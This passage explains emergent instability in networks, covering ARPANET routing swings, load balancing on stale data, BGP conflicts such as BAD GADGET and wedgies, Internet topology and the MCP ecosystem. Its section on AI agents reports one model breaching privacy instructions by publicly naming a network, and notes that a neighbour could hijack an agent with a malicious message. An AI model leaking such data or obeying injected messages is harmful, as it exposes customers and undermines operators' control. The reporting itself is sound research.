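
Timers without jitter turned up again in the 1990s, in routers running BGP, the protocol that connects separate networks into one Internet. Labovitz and colleagues (1998) found in *Internet Routing Instability* that most updates recurred every 30 or 60 seconds, and that one popular make of router used a fixed 30-second timer. They conjectured that these routers could synchronise as in Floyd and Jacobson's model. CAIDA, an Internet research centre, reports in a summary that follow-up experiments confirmed fixed timers as a cause of the regular updates.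 That finding leaves the conjecture open, because a router with a fixed timer sends updates at regular intervals whether or not it is synchronised with others.

### The ARPANET's swinging routes

On the ARPANET, the trouble came from measurements that every switch shared. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes a routing scheme, installed in 1979, that sent packets along the path with the lowest total delay. Each switch measured the delay on its outgoing links, averaged it over ten seconds and reported any significant change to the whole network. All the switches then recalculated their routes.

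This worked well on a quiet network, where delay depends mainly on the length and speed of a link. On a busy network, most of the delay comes from queues, which depend on where the switches send their traffic. A link's measured delay is then a poor predictor of its delay after all the switches have responded to the measurement.

Khanna and Zinky give the example of two regions joined by two identical links, A and B. Suppose each link can carry 56 kilobits a second and the regions exchange 80. An even split would put 40 on each link, which both could handle. But if most of the traffic starts on A, a queue builds up there, and the switches report a long delay on A and almost none on B. Every switch therefore moves its traffic to B. Ten seconds later B has the queue and A is idle, so the switches move everything back. The traffic keeps swinging until the load falls. At any moment only one link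 is in use, so the regions can exchange at most 56 kilobits a second over links that could together carry 112.

The route swings leave half the capacity unused, unlike the congestion collapse of 1986, when needless copies of packets filled the links. Each large change in delay also triggers more routing messages and route calculations, and packets sometimes take a long detour for no benefit.

Khanna and Zinky identified three causes. First, reported delays covered too wide a range. A busy 56-kilobit link could look 20 times worse than an idle one, and a busy 9.6-kilobit link could look 127 times worse than an idle 56-kilobit one, so in principle a path of 127 links could seem better than a direct connection. Second, a link's delay could change by any amount from one report to the next. Third, all the switches adjusted their routes at the same time, because they gave routing updates high priority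 and the updates crossed the network in much less time than the interval between them.

### The revision of July 1987

The revision kept the route calculation and changed only the cost that switches reported for each link. Each switch converted the measured delay into an estimate of how full the link was, and averaged this with the previous estimate. For an ordinary 56-kilobit link, the cost stayed at its minimum of 30 units until the link was half full, then rose to at most 90. A full link therefore had no higher a cost than three idle links in a row. The cost could change between consecutive reports by only a little more than half the cost of an idle link.

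In the two-region example, when the cost of A rises, only the switches for which B is almost as close now move their traffic to B. If A is still too full at the next report, switches with slightly longer detours do the same. Khanna and Zinky calculated the effect for an average link, using the ARPANET's layout and peak traffic in July 1987. If the link's normal traffic would fill 75% of its capacity, the old scheme reported a cost equal to that of four idle links and drove away more than 90% of the traffic. The new one reported a cost equal to that of two and drove away less than 30%. Traffic could still swing around its balance point, but only within limits.

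Between May and August 1987, the average round-trip delay at peak hours fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, although traffic rose by 13%. The number of packets dropped because of congestion also fell sharply. The shortest possible paths for the August traffic were 18% shorter on average, and Khanna and Zinky attributed part of the improvement to this and most of it to the new routing metric. Messages did take more direct routes, crossing 24% more links than necessary in May and 14% more in August.

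The revision didn't stop the switches from recalculating all at once. An ARPANET packet carried only its destination, and each switch chose the next link independently. If some switches used new costs while others used old ones, packets could loop. Staggering the recalculations would have required extensive changes to packet forwarding and to the packets themselves.

In both cases, machines followed the same rules with too little randomness to keep them from acting in unison. The routers affected one another through small delays to their timers. The ARPANET's switches affected one another by responding to shared reports, which their responses then made out of date. Khanna and Zinky argued that under heavy load, routing should aim to give the average route a good path, because trying to give every route the best path makes the routes interfere with each other.

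### Choosing a server from old information

The same problem can arise whenever many independent users, AI agents among them, choose a server from the same out-of-date list. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* studies a simple version. Tasks arrive at random at a group of servers, and a bulletin board shows how many tasks were waiting at each server at the last update. With up-to-date information, it is often best to join the shortest queue. But even a short delay between updates can make joining the shortest queue worse than picking a server at random, especially when the servers are busy.

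For example, if 100 servers can each finish one task a second and run at 90% of capacity, they receive about 90 tasks a second. If the board updates every ten seconds, about 900 tasks arrive between updates. If ten servers had empty queues at the last update and every task goes to one of them, each gets about 90 tasks in the time it takes to finish ten, while the other servers run out of work. Mitzenmacher calls this herd behaviour and compares it to a supermarket announcing that a new checkout has opened.

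A better rule is to pick two servers at random and join the one with the shorter posted queue. At this load, a task spends an average of ten seconds in the system when its server is chosen purely at random. With the two-server rule, the average was 3.2 seconds when the queue information was one second old, 4.9 when it was five seconds old and 6.7 when it was ten seconds old. Checking three servers was often worse than checking two, because it sent more tasks to the same few queues. When updates are very rare, a purely random choice works best.

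Varying the age of the information also helps. When Mitzenmacher gave each task information of a random age, with the same average as before, even joining the shortest queue worked far better. Tasks that arrived together no longer had the same information, and some had information that was nearly current. Another remedy is to add each new task to the board as soon as it picks a server. TranSend, a service running on a cluster of computers, used essentially this method after its developers saw queue lengths swing rapidly.

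Long travel times have the same effect as old information. *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (He, Yang and Yu, 2025) simulates two service stations, each 100 minutes away from the customers and running at 99% of capacity. Sending everyone to the station with fewer customers made the numbers at the two stations swing in opposite directions, and the average total number of customers was nearly three times what it was with no travel time. Breaking ties at random only delayed the start of the swings. The proposed remedy, which resembles the ARPANET's, is to divide customers roughly in proportion to each station's capacity and send only a small extra fraction to the shorter queue.

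Large computing clusters still face this problem. *Load Balancing Policies in Heterogeneous Systems* (2025) notes that checking the queues of all n servers can take 2n messages per request, so the programs that assign the work often rely on old information. Even with current information, many such programs can all pick the same server at once. *Stochastic Coordination in Heterogeneous Load Balancing Systems* (Goren, 2021) describes this as a paradox in which better information gives worse performance. Some production systems avoid this crowding by having each program check only a random sample of servers. *Asymptotically Optimal Load Balancing in Large-scale Heterogeneous Systems with Multiple Dispatchers* (2020) points out that inaccurate information can also help, because programs with different errors choose different queues. But Goren cites earlier work showing that, at least when all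 servers are equally powerful, programs can use accurate information without crowding onto the same ones.

These remedies work less well if users put their own speed first. Mitzenmacher tested a case where most tasks follow the two-server rule but some go to the shortest queue listed on the whole board. With information one second old and 1% of tasks choosing the shortest queue, those tasks finished in 2.2 seconds on average and the rest in 3.2. With information ten seconds old and 25% choosing it, those tasks took 10.9 seconds and the rest took 8.2. The average for all tasks rose from 6.7 seconds to 8.9, so choosing the shortest queue slowed both groups.

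## Routing between networks: sensible policies with no stable outcome

The ARPANET's operators could steady its oscillating routes by changing one formula on every switch. Today's Internet has no single operator who could do that. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) put its size at at least 11,500 separately run networks and 30,000 connections between them. Internet providers, companies and universities run these networks, each with its own costs and contracts. The networks exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and each chooses among the routes it is offered according to its own private policy.

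A network that holds a block of addresses announces it to its neighbours. A neighbour that decides to use the route adds its own number to the announcement and may pass it on, so every announcement lists the networks along the path. To avoid loops, a network ignores any announcement that already contains its own number.

Each network's staff decide which announcements to accept, which route to use and which neighbours to tell about it. When a router has several routes to the same addresses, it first compares their local preference, a number that its own network assigns. It chooses the route through the fewest networks only if those numbers are equal. A company can therefore send traffic through five networks when two would do, because the longer route is cheaper. Networks don't share their local preferences, so the company's neighbours can see which route it chose but not why.

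If every network took the shortest path, routes would always settle. There is no such guarantee when networks choose routes by their own preferences, and in the 1990s researchers found policies that would keep a group of networks changing routes forever.

### Three networks that never settle

Griffin and Wilfong, in *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties*, published a small example in 1999 and named it BAD GADGET. Networks 1, 2 and 3 have links to one another, and each has a direct link to network 0, which all three want to reach. Each would rather go through one particular neighbour than use its own direct link, perhaps because the direct link is slow:

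- Network 1 prefers the route 1-3-0 to 1-0.
- Network 2 prefers 2-1-0 to 2-0.
- Network 3 prefers 3-2-0 to 3-0.

Any longer route comes last. Suppose all three start on their direct links and then update one at a time.

| Step | What happens | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All use their direct links | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
| 1 | Network 1 switches to its favourite route | 1-3-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
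| 2 | Network 3 does the same | 1-3-0 (out of date) | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 3 | Network 1 has lost its route and goes back to its direct link | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 4 | Network 2 switches to its favourite route | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-2-0 (out of date) |
| 5 | Network 3 goes back to its direct link | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-0 |
| 6 | Network 1 switches to its favourite route | 1-3-0 | 2-1-0 (out of date) | 3-0 |
| 7 | Network 2 goes back to its direct link | 1-3-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |

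The routes after step 7 are the same as after step 1, so the cycle repeats.

No order of updates can make the routes settle. A network can have its favourite route only while the neighbour it relies on is using a direct link. In a stable arrangement, each network would therefore use its direct link exactly when that neighbour did not. Network 3 relies on network 2, network 2 on network 1, and network 1 on network 3, so direct and indirect routes would have to alternate around a ring of three, which is impossible. Griffin and Wilfong reached the same result by examining all 16 possible routing trees, which symmetry reduces to six cases.

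Stale reports caused the ARPANET's swings, but this oscillation happens because the networks have no stable arrangement, so fresher information wouldn't stop it. Removing any one network would stop it. Without network 3, for example, network 1 keeps its direct link, network 2 goes through network 1, and neither route changes again. The oscillation passes the three-part test for emergence, because no specification calls for it and any two of the networks settle on stable routes without the third.

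Griffin and Wilfong admitted that BAD GADGET might look contrived to an operator, so they added a more plausible case called SURPRISE. Networks 1, 2 and 3 reach a popular web portal through network 4, which has a very fast line to it. Network 0 also has a line to the portal, but the others avoid it because it is poor. Each of the three has a backup route through a neighbour in case its link to network 4 fails. Network 3's staff chose network 2 as their backup without knowing that it also connects to network 0. Network 1's staff have been too busy to revise an old backup rule that has never been used. Everything works until someone cuts the cable between network 4 and the portal. The backup rules then all take effect at once, and the three networks behave like BAD GADGET.

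### Finding conflicts in advance

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) state the problem in a general form in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*. Each network ranks its acceptable paths in order of preference. In a solution, every network uses the best path on its list that its neighbours' paths allow. This is an equilibrium, because no network can do better by changing its route alone, but the routes may not be the best for the group. Some sets of policies have no solution and others have several. Even when there is exactly one, BGP can keep changing routes without reaching it.

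Griffin and colleagues proved that BGP, in their simplified model, can fail to settle only if the policies contain a dispute wheel. This is a ring of networks, each with its own path to the destination, called a spoke. Each network ranks its own spoke no higher than the route that follows the rim to the next network and then takes that network's spoke. In BAD GADGET, the spokes are the direct links. Without a dispute wheel, there is exactly one solution, the networks always reach it, and routes still settle after any combination of link failures. With one, routes may or may not settle.

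The wheel also explains why shortest-path routing is safe. Suppose every link has a positive cost and every network prefers cheaper paths. A dispute wheel would then require, for each network i on the ring:

```
cost(rim i) + cost(spoke i+1) ≤ cost(spoke i)
```

Adding these inequalities around the ring puts each spoke's cost once on each side, so the spoke costs cancel. This leaves a total rim cost of zero or less, which is impossible when every link has a positive cost.

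Griffin and Wilfong proved that deciding whether arbitrary policies have any stable outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If two networks each prefer to go through the other, they can settle with either one using its direct link, so the pair works as a switch, and n such pairs have 2ⁿ possible settings. The proof attaches a BAD GADGET that stops oscillating only if the switches are set to a solution of the puzzle. A fast test for whether routes can settle would therefore also be a fast test for whether any such puzzle has a solution. Checking whether a system with a stable outcome would still have one after link failures is at least as hard.

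Real policies may be easier to check than these constructions suggest. In *BGP Safety with Spurious Updates* (2010), Suchara, Fabrikant and Rexford gave a fast method for checking virtually every kind of policy operators use. But checking requires knowing the policies. Griffin and colleagues noted that networks did not share theirs widely, or published only incomplete versions. Gao and Rexford doubted that providers would keep a public register up to date even if they agreed to reveal their policies.

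### Why commercial contracts make routes settle

Despite these possibilities, Griffin and Wilfong knew of no case in which a policy conflict had caused lasting instability on the real Internet. Gao and Rexford suggested that the explanation might be commercial. Most connections between networks follow one of two kinds of contract. A customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the Internet, while peers, usually networks of similar size, exchange traffic between their respective customers free of charge. Gao and Rexford proved that routes always settle if three conditions hold:

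- Networks tell their customers about all their routes, but tell their providers and peers only about their own addresses and their customers' addresses.
- No network is a provider, even indirectly, to its own provider.
- Every network prefers routes through its customers to routes through its peers or providers.

These conditions mostly match what firms would do anyway. A network that announced one provider's routes to another would carry traffic between them without payment. A city network typically buys access from a regional one, which buys from a national one, and the national network is very unlikely to become the city network's customer. A network also doesn't have to pay its customers to carry traffic. It can still rank its customer routes among themselves in any order, and likewise its peer and provider routes.

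The proof follows an announcement up the hierarchy, from the network that holds the addresses to its providers, then to their providers. Each network on the way picks one of its customer routes. This choice is final because its customers have already settled and no route from a peer or provider can displace it. Networks without a customer route then choose from the top of the hierarchy down. When each one chooses, its providers have already settled, and its peers offer it only customer routes, which settled on the way up. Gao and Rexford then showed that the networks reach the same stable state in whatever order they act, as long as every network keeps getting a turn. Routes also settle if links or networks disappear.

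BAD GADGET can't meet these conditions if network 0 is a customer of the other three. Network 1 then has a customer route over its direct link, so it may prefer the route through network 3 only if network 3 is also its customer. Likewise, network 1 must be a customer of network 2, and network 2 a customer of network 3. Each of the three would then be an indirect provider to its own provider.

BGP does not enforce any of this. A router accepts whatever preferences its operator enters, so stability depends on business practice. Gao and Rexford wrote that ordinary practice "might well explain" the absence of lasting oscillations, but they did not measure how many networks followed it. Griffin and colleagues pointed out that one company often owns several networks, and rules that make economic sense between separate firms may not hold between networks with the same owner.

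### Routes that settle in the wrong place

Even an ordinary backup connection can break the preference rule. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) describes how such connections can leave the Internet in a stable state that nobody intended. Suppose a company buys its main connection from provider A and a backup from provider B. B is a customer of a larger provider, C, which is a peer of A. The company labels its announcement to B "backup only" to ask B to use that link only when it has no other route.

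1. In normal times, C learns from A how to reach the company and tells B. B sends its traffic the long way, through C and A, and the backup link stays idle.
2. The main link fails, and A and C withdraw their routes. B starts using the backup link and announces it to C, which announces it to A. All traffic now reaches the company over the backup link, as intended.
3. The main link comes back, and A announces it to C. But C now also has a route through B, its customer, and prefers customer routes to peer routes. C keeps the route through B and sends B no news of the main link.

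Traffic from B and C therefore stays on the backup link, even though the main link and all the equipment are working. C follows the Gao-Rexford preference rule, but B breaks it at the company's request by ranking a provider's route above a customer's. Gao and Rexford had also proposed that every network give the lowest preference to any route that uses a backup link. That requires cooperation, because the "backup" label has to be passed along with the route, and C doesn't act on the label in this example.

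The company can restore the intended routes by briefly shutting down its backup connection, even though that connection is carrying traffic. If it has two backup providers, shutting down the busy connection may only move the traffic to the other backup. The company then has to shut down both at once, even though one looks idle.

Working this out is the hard part, because the cause lies in the policies of distant networks. Griffin and Huston concluded that no single operator has enough information to identify the cause or plan the repair. They expected such states to become more common as networks became more densely connected. Thirteen years later, Griffin (2018) gave operators at a meeting in Moscow much the same warning in *BGP Wedgies, and how to avoid them*.

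### Damping that delayed recovery

Engineers also tried to stabilise routes without examining the policies behind them. Route flap damping makes a router temporarily ignore routes that change too often. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) lists the goals of damping as reducing router load and preventing sustained oscillation, without slowing recovery for generally stable routes.

A router with damping keeps a penalty score for each block of addresses that each neighbour announces. Every change to the route adds to the score, which decays exponentially. If the score passes a threshold, the router stops using the route until the score falls to a second, lower threshold. Suppose each change adds 1,000 points, the router drops a route at 2,000 points and restores it at 750, and scores halve every 15 minutes. Three changes in quick succession bring the score to about 3,000, and the router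 then doesn't use the route for half an hour, even if it doesn't change again.

*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) found that damping could significantly delay the recovery of relatively stable routes. One failure can look to a distant router like many changes. When a route disappears, the routers along the way try their remaining alternatives one after another, and they may announce several that no longer work. These announcements can push the damping score over the threshold.

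Pei, Massey and Zhang reported in 2005 that damping worked as intended only when a route kept changing. In their simulations, false alarms of this kind accounted for 30% of the delay after a single disturbance. They also found that when one router restored a route, its new announcements could affect the penalties at other routers and so interfere with their damping. Most operators eventually switched damping off because it was hardest on well-connected networks, whose changes produce the most messages.

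Damping doesn't resolve policy conflicts either. Griffin and colleagues observed that it only makes the oscillation run in "slow motion", and that the symptoms look the same as those of a faulty router. Suchara and colleagues showed that damping can even start an oscillation. In one of their examples, the three networks have the same preferences as in BAD GADGET, except that network 3 ranks the long route 3-2-1-0 first, which removes the conflict. Network 3 always goes through network 2 and never announces its direct link, so network 1 stays on its own direct link and network 2 goes through network 1. But if damping makes network 3 ignore network 2 for a while, network 3 falls back on its direct link and announces it. Network 1 then switches to 1-3-0, and network 2 loses its route through network 1. When the damping ends, all three change back, and those changes can trigger damping again.

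### AI agents in place of phone calls

Fixing a fault that involves several networks can take hours of phone calls between operators today, and many smaller problems never get solved. *Instantiating the Knowledge Plane* (Pereira, Sherry and Thaker, 2026), a paper for a networking workshop in November 2026, proposes giving this work to AI agents. The term "knowledge plane" comes from a 2003 proposal by David Clark and colleagues for intelligent agents that would manage the Internet together, which the software of the time couldn't do.

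Under the new proposal, each network's agent would inspect that network's equipment and exchange messages with neighbouring networks' agents in ordinary language, so operators would not have to agree on a new data format for each new kind of problem. An agent could also decide case by case how much of its network's private information to reveal.

Pereira and colleagues tested the idea on a small emulated network with four models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B. In one set of tests, a student could not reach the website acm.org. When the cause was a mistaken firewall rule at the university, all four models found it. When the cause was an outdated address record at the university's provider, three found it, but Qwen blamed routing. When the web server was overloaded, only Opus and GPT handled it correctly. GLM mistook harmless requests from another network for an attack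 and publicly named that network, violating its privacy instructions.

Another test recreated a 2022 attack in which a small hosting company falsely announced that it could carry traffic to some of Amazon's addresses. The announcement had passed the automatic checks in use at the time. Three of the models rejected it, partly because Amazon's agent denied authorising it, but Qwen accepted it.

In the last test, an agent replaced BGP and chose routes by reading its network's contracts. One provider charged $1 per megabit per second. The other charged $5 for better service, but did not bill for the busiest 10% of measurements in each 30-day period, equivalent to three days. With Opus or GPT, the agent sent short daily peaks through the expensive provider without paying for them, and returned to the cheap one when a peak lasted for days. With Qwen, it switched between the two arbitrarily. With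 GLM, it interpreted the billing rule correctly at first, but after using up the free allowance it wrongly stopped using the expensive provider permanently.

Such agents might help a company stuck on its backup link, because they could ask distant networks about their policies. Pereira and colleagues did not test such a case, or a conflict like BAD GADGET. In their routing test, only one network had a choice, and it was between two providers, which the Gao-Rexford conditions allow a network to rank in any order. Agents working for the operators of networks 1, 2 and 3 could discover the conflict by talking to one another, but at least one network would still have to give up its preferred route.

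Pereira and colleagues don't think the idea is ready for use. Running a leading model for every part of the Internet would cost far too much, though using one agent per network and smaller models for easy questions would help. Agents remain unpredictable, and a neighbour could take control of one by sending it a malicious message. An agent that shares too little may leave a fault unsolved, while one that shares too much exposes customers, as GLM did. Networks may also withhold information or lie to gain an advantage. Researchers have mostly studied teams of language-model agents that share a goal, and Pereira and colleagues write that there are still no suitable measures of success for negotiation between agents with conflicting goals.

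## The Internet's shape: hubs, a few dominant protocols and a disputed explanation

Contracts between networks determine which networks connect to each other and which routes they use, and nobody planned the resulting map. In 1999 the brothers Michalis, Petros and Christos Faloutsos studied several maps of the connections between networks and an older map of routers. Most networks had only a few connections, while a handful had hundreds.

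The counts appeared to follow a power law, meaning that the number of nodes (here, networks or routers) with at least d connections is proportional to 1/d^α, where α is a constant. If α is 1 and 1,000 nodes have at least ten connections, then 100 nodes have at least 100 connections and ten have at least 1,000. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because extreme values are far more common in it than in, say, people's heights.

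### Preferential attachment and the Achilles' heel

Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed an explanation in the same year. In their model, a network grows one node at a time, and each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many links, which they called preferential attachment. If the chance of getting a link is proportional to the links a node already has, a node with 30 links is ten times as likely to get the next one as a node with three. Nodes with an early lead extend it, and link counts end up following a power law. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* (Li, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) traces the idea to a 1925 model of how many species each plant genus contains, and to Herbert Simon's 1955 work on incomes, city sizes and word frequencies.

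Barabási and Albert called these networks "scale-free", and the well-connected nodes became known as hubs. A random failure does little harm to such a network because it nearly always hits a node with few links. But in 2000, Albert, Barabási and Hawoong Jeong reported that an attacker could break the network into isolated pieces by removing a few hubs. They called this the Achilles' heel of the Internet. If they were right, engineers had overlooked a basic weakness in a network known for surviving the loss of routers.

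### Same connection counts, opposite structures

Li and colleagues replied that a list of connection counts reveals very little about a network's structure. For example, two small graphs with different structures can each have one hub with six links (H), six small routers with four links each (r) and 18 home computers with one link each.

```
Star                         Chain

 r   r   r                   H - r - r - r - r - r - r
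   \ | /                     |   |   |   |   |   |   |
     H                       5   2   2   2   2   2   3
   / | \
 r   r   r                   (numbers are home computers)

(each r has 3 home computers)
```

The two graphs have the same connection counts but fail in opposite ways:

| Home computers in the largest group that can still communicate | Star | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has failed | 18 | 18 |
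| The hub fails | 3 | 13 |
| A small router fails (in the chain, the third from the hub) | 15 | 9 |

In the star, the hub is the weak point. In the chain, an ordinary router in the middle matters more than the hub. Li and colleagues proposed a measure, s, to tell such cases apart. For each link, multiply the connection counts of the nodes at its two ends, then add up the results:

```
star:   6×(6×4) + 18×(4×1)                      = 216
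chain:  5×(6×1) + 1×(6×4) + 5×(4×4) + 13×(4×1)  = 186
```

A high value means that well-connected nodes tend to link to one another. The Achilles' heel argument depends on this tendency, which the power law alone doesn't guarantee.

Li and colleagues made the same point with four larger networks that all had the same set of power-law connection counts. One had hubs in the middle, as preferential attachment would suggest. Another imitated the way an Internet provider builds its network. A router can handle only a limited amount of total traffic, so it can serve either many slow connections or a few fast ones. Providers therefore put the routers with the most connections at the edge, where they gather traffic from many homes, and join them through a core of routers that each have a few very fast links.

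The engineered network could carry nearly 300 gigabits a second. The paper gives two figures for the hub-centred network, 0.6 and 5.9 gigabits a second, and the engineered network's capacity was about 50 times even the higher one. Removing the most connected routers broke up the hub-centred network but reduced the engineered network's capacity by only about 8%. An attacker had to remove the core routers, which had few connections, to break up the engineered network.

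The router maps also had problems. Researchers drew them with traceroute, a program that lists the addresses that reply along the path to a destination. A router with several addresses can therefore look like several routers. Traceroute also can't detect equipment below the IP layer, so if 50 routers connect through a link-layer switching network, each can appear to have direct links to the other 49. A map drawn from a few starting points includes most of the links near those points but misses many farther away. Li and colleagues called the data "highly ambiguous" and said researchers had also made statistical errors, partly by using a type of plot that can make other distributions look like power laws. They saw little evidence that connection counts on the Internet as a whole follow a power law.

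This shows that a power law does not by itself imply an Achilles' heel. It is weaker evidence about the real Internet, because the engineered network was a small model built by hand to match a chosen set of counts. The argument that real networks resemble it relies on what is known about routers and how providers use them. That argument applies less well to the map of whole networks, where a large provider can spread thousands of connections over many routers.

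Whether the pattern is emergent depends on which explanation is right. Preferential attachment requires newcomers to respond to the links others have made. But under the engineering explanation, a single provider building alone would still put its most connected routers at the edge, so the pattern fails the isolation condition of the three-part test.

### The hourglass and the EvoArch model

The Internet's protocols are concentrated too. A huge variety of applications run on the Internet, and its packets travel over fibre, copper and radio. Between the applications and the physical links, nearly all traffic uses IP and one of two transport protocols, TCP or the simpler UDP, which doesn't resend lost data. Engineers call this structure an hourglass because a diagram of the protocols is wide at the top and bottom and narrow in the middle.

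The middle was once wider. IP still had several rivals in the early 1990s, including IPX, from the software company Novell. In 2011, Akhshabi and Dovrolis, in *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture*, asked whether competition could produce the shape without anyone intending it. Their model, EvoArch, ignores what protocols do and follows a few rules:

1. There are ten layers, with ten protocols in each at the start. In every round, new protocols equal to 5% of the total join at random layers.
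2. A protocol's users are the protocols one layer up that rely on it. Each protocol in the second layer has a 90% chance of using any given protocol in the bottom layer. The chance falls by ten percentage points with each layer, because services get more specialised towards the top.
3. A protocol is worth the total value of its users. Each protocol in the top layer is worth 1.
4. A protocol faces competition from any other in its layer that serves at least 60% of its users.
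5. If its strongest competitor is worth more, the protocol may die. With r as its own value divided by the competitor's, the chance in each round is e^(−r/(1−r)). A protocol worth half as much as its competitor has a 37% chance of dying, while one worth 90% as much has a chance of about 1 in 8,000. Any protocol that relied only on the dead one dies with it.

Under these rules, protocols die mostly in the middle layers. Suppose the layer above contains ten equally valuable protocols. Near the bottom, where each of the ten has a 90% chance of using a given protocol, that protocol will usually have between eight and ten users. Even a protocol with eight users and a competitor with ten has less than a 2% chance of dying. In the middle, where the chance of being used is 50%, a protocol usually has between three and seven users. One with three users and a competitor with seven has a 47% chance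 of dying. Near the top, protocols have about one user each and seldom share it, so they hardly compete.

Akhshabi and Dovrolis ran the model 1,000 times. The network typically narrowed from the bottom layer up to the sixth, then widened towards the top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect hourglass, the median run scored almost 0.95 by round 100. When they varied all the main settings at random, 68% of runs still scored above 0.9. However, every run assumed that services become more specialised towards the top, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

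In a typical run, one protocol in the sixth layer survived for more than half of the 100 rounds, while 90% of the others in that layer lasted less than 20. In a version where protocols also differed in quality, about 30% of these long-lived protocols were in the lower half of the quality range. Dovrolis said in a Georgia Tech news release that the survivors are often lower-quality protocols that appeared early and had the right connections.

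The model may also explain why IPv6, the successor to the current version of IP, has spread slowly. IPv6 offers many more addresses but otherwise much the same services, so it competes directly with an established protocol. TCP/IP avoided competing with the telephone network in the 1970s and 1980s because it carried email and files rather than calls. In another version of the model, new protocols were less likely to enter a layer where they risked an early death, which made the dominant protocol practically impossible to displace.

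Unlike preferential attachment, EvoArch links each new protocol at random to the protocols it uses, without favouring popular ones. Popularity affects only which protocols survive.

The model divided opinion. According to *Hourglass paper at SIGCOMM ’11* (2011), a post on a Boston University blog, the paper presenting it was easily the most discussed in the conference's hallways, and detractors said the model didn't even approximate reality. Akhshabi and Dovrolis printed some of their reviewers' objections. One was that Akhshabi and Dovrolis knew in advance what shape the model had to produce and could adjust it until it did. They did fit the model to the real Internet by trial and error, although they hadn't built in the findings about long-lived and low-quality protocols. Another reviewer argued that there is a single protocol in the middle simply because computers everywhere need a common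 system of addresses and there is little reason to have two. Akhshabi and Dovrolis answered that this doesn't explain why the layers widen above and below.

### A designer's explanation

Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, explains the shape by what the middle layer promises. A specification S1 is weaker than S2 if S2 guarantees everything that S1 does. Beck's theorem then has two parts:

```
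Whatever can be built on S1 can also be built on S2.
Whatever can provide S2 can also provide S1.
```

For example, S2 might guarantee that every packet arrives in order, while S1 only attempts delivery. A radio link that loses packets can provide S1 as it stands but needs extra machinery to provide S2. A weaker middle layer therefore works over more technologies but supports the same applications or fewer. Beck advises listing the necessary applications and choosing the weakest specification that supports them all. IP fits this description because it only attempts delivery, and programs that need reliable delivery can get it from TCP.

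Beck only sketched parts of the proof, and the theory can't determine which applications are necessary. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) adds that strengthening or weakening the middle layer sometimes doesn't change the range of applications or of technologies.

Beck's account explains how one protocol that guarantees little can connect so many technologies and applications, but not why it should beat a rival that guarantees equally little. EvoArch explains how one rival can win, but its explanation would be the same if IP guaranteed perfect delivery. IP both guaranteed little and arrived early, so its success doesn't favour either account.

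Institutions also affected which protocols became dominant. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, recount that the ARPANET permanently disabled its older protocol on 1 January 1983, leaving only TCP/IP in operation. The main rival was then OSI, a set of protocols backed by the European Community, IBM and the Digital Equipment Corporation. OSI's committees aimed to finish the specifications before anyone had working software, and compromises between their members made the results very complex. TCP/IP's developers had to show working programs, and universities were already using them. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email sent over TCP/IP.

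### How many MCP servers and tools there are

MCP, which connects AI agents to tools, now has a similar place between many AI applications and many services. Estimates of its size depend on where researchers look and what they count. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,630 entries from six online marketplaces and found that only about half were valid projects. The rest included placeholders, copies and abandoned work. Only 6.9% of projects appeared in four or more marketplaces. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) gathered over 10,000 servers, of which only 862 appeared in all three catalogues it compared.

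Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, made the most detailed count of MCP servers. An initial search found 73,338 possible servers. Stein then removed duplicates, servers with no GitHub stars, and entries that weren't servers or didn't describe their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, up from about 4,900 tools thirteen months earlier. Bucknall and colleagues note that MCP servers passed 70,000 in 15 months, while the Internet took about two decades to reach that many computers. That comparison uses the count before filtering, and only about a quarter of those entries remained after it.

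Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, found 148,919 GitHub projects that build on MCP in any way and kept the 33,319 that showed signs of serious work or outside interest. The number of new projects per month rose to 2,144 in April 2025, levelled off for the rest of the year, and then climbed to 4,026 in March 2026.

### How concentrated their use is

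Monthly downloads of MCP servers rose from about 80,000 to 14 million in the 13 months to February 2026. Downloads were very unevenly spread. Servers published by registered companies such as Microsoft and PayPal accounted for about 5% of the tools in Stein's collection but 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Servers mainly for software development and other IT work received 90% of downloads.

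These figures are only a rough measure of how much the servers are used. Stein could match download records to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. A download records an installation, so a tool that an agent installs once and calls a thousand times counts once. A company that sets up a new virtual machine every hour may add a download each time. Servers that agents reach over the Internet need no download.

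Servers are concentrated in a few marketplaces. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) collected 6,137 servers, over two-thirds of them from three marketplaces.

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact 179 remote MCP servers and reached 76, of which 65 had addresses on Cloudflare's network. Sohail measured the concentration of hosting networks by squaring each network's share of the servers and adding up the squares, which gives 1 if a single network has them all. The result was 0.74, and American competition authorities regard anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated.

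But 150 of the 179 servers came from one marketplace, Smithery, which also hosts servers. The 56 Smithery servers that answered were all on the same Smithery domain, which suggests they were all on Cloudflare's network. If so, Cloudflare had only 9 of the other 20 servers that answered, and the same measure for those 20 is about 0.28, barely over the threshold. As with the early router maps, much of the apparent hub comes from where the measurement started. A Cloudflare address may also belong to a relay in front of a server hosted elsewhere, although a failure at Cloudflare could still cut agents off from that server.

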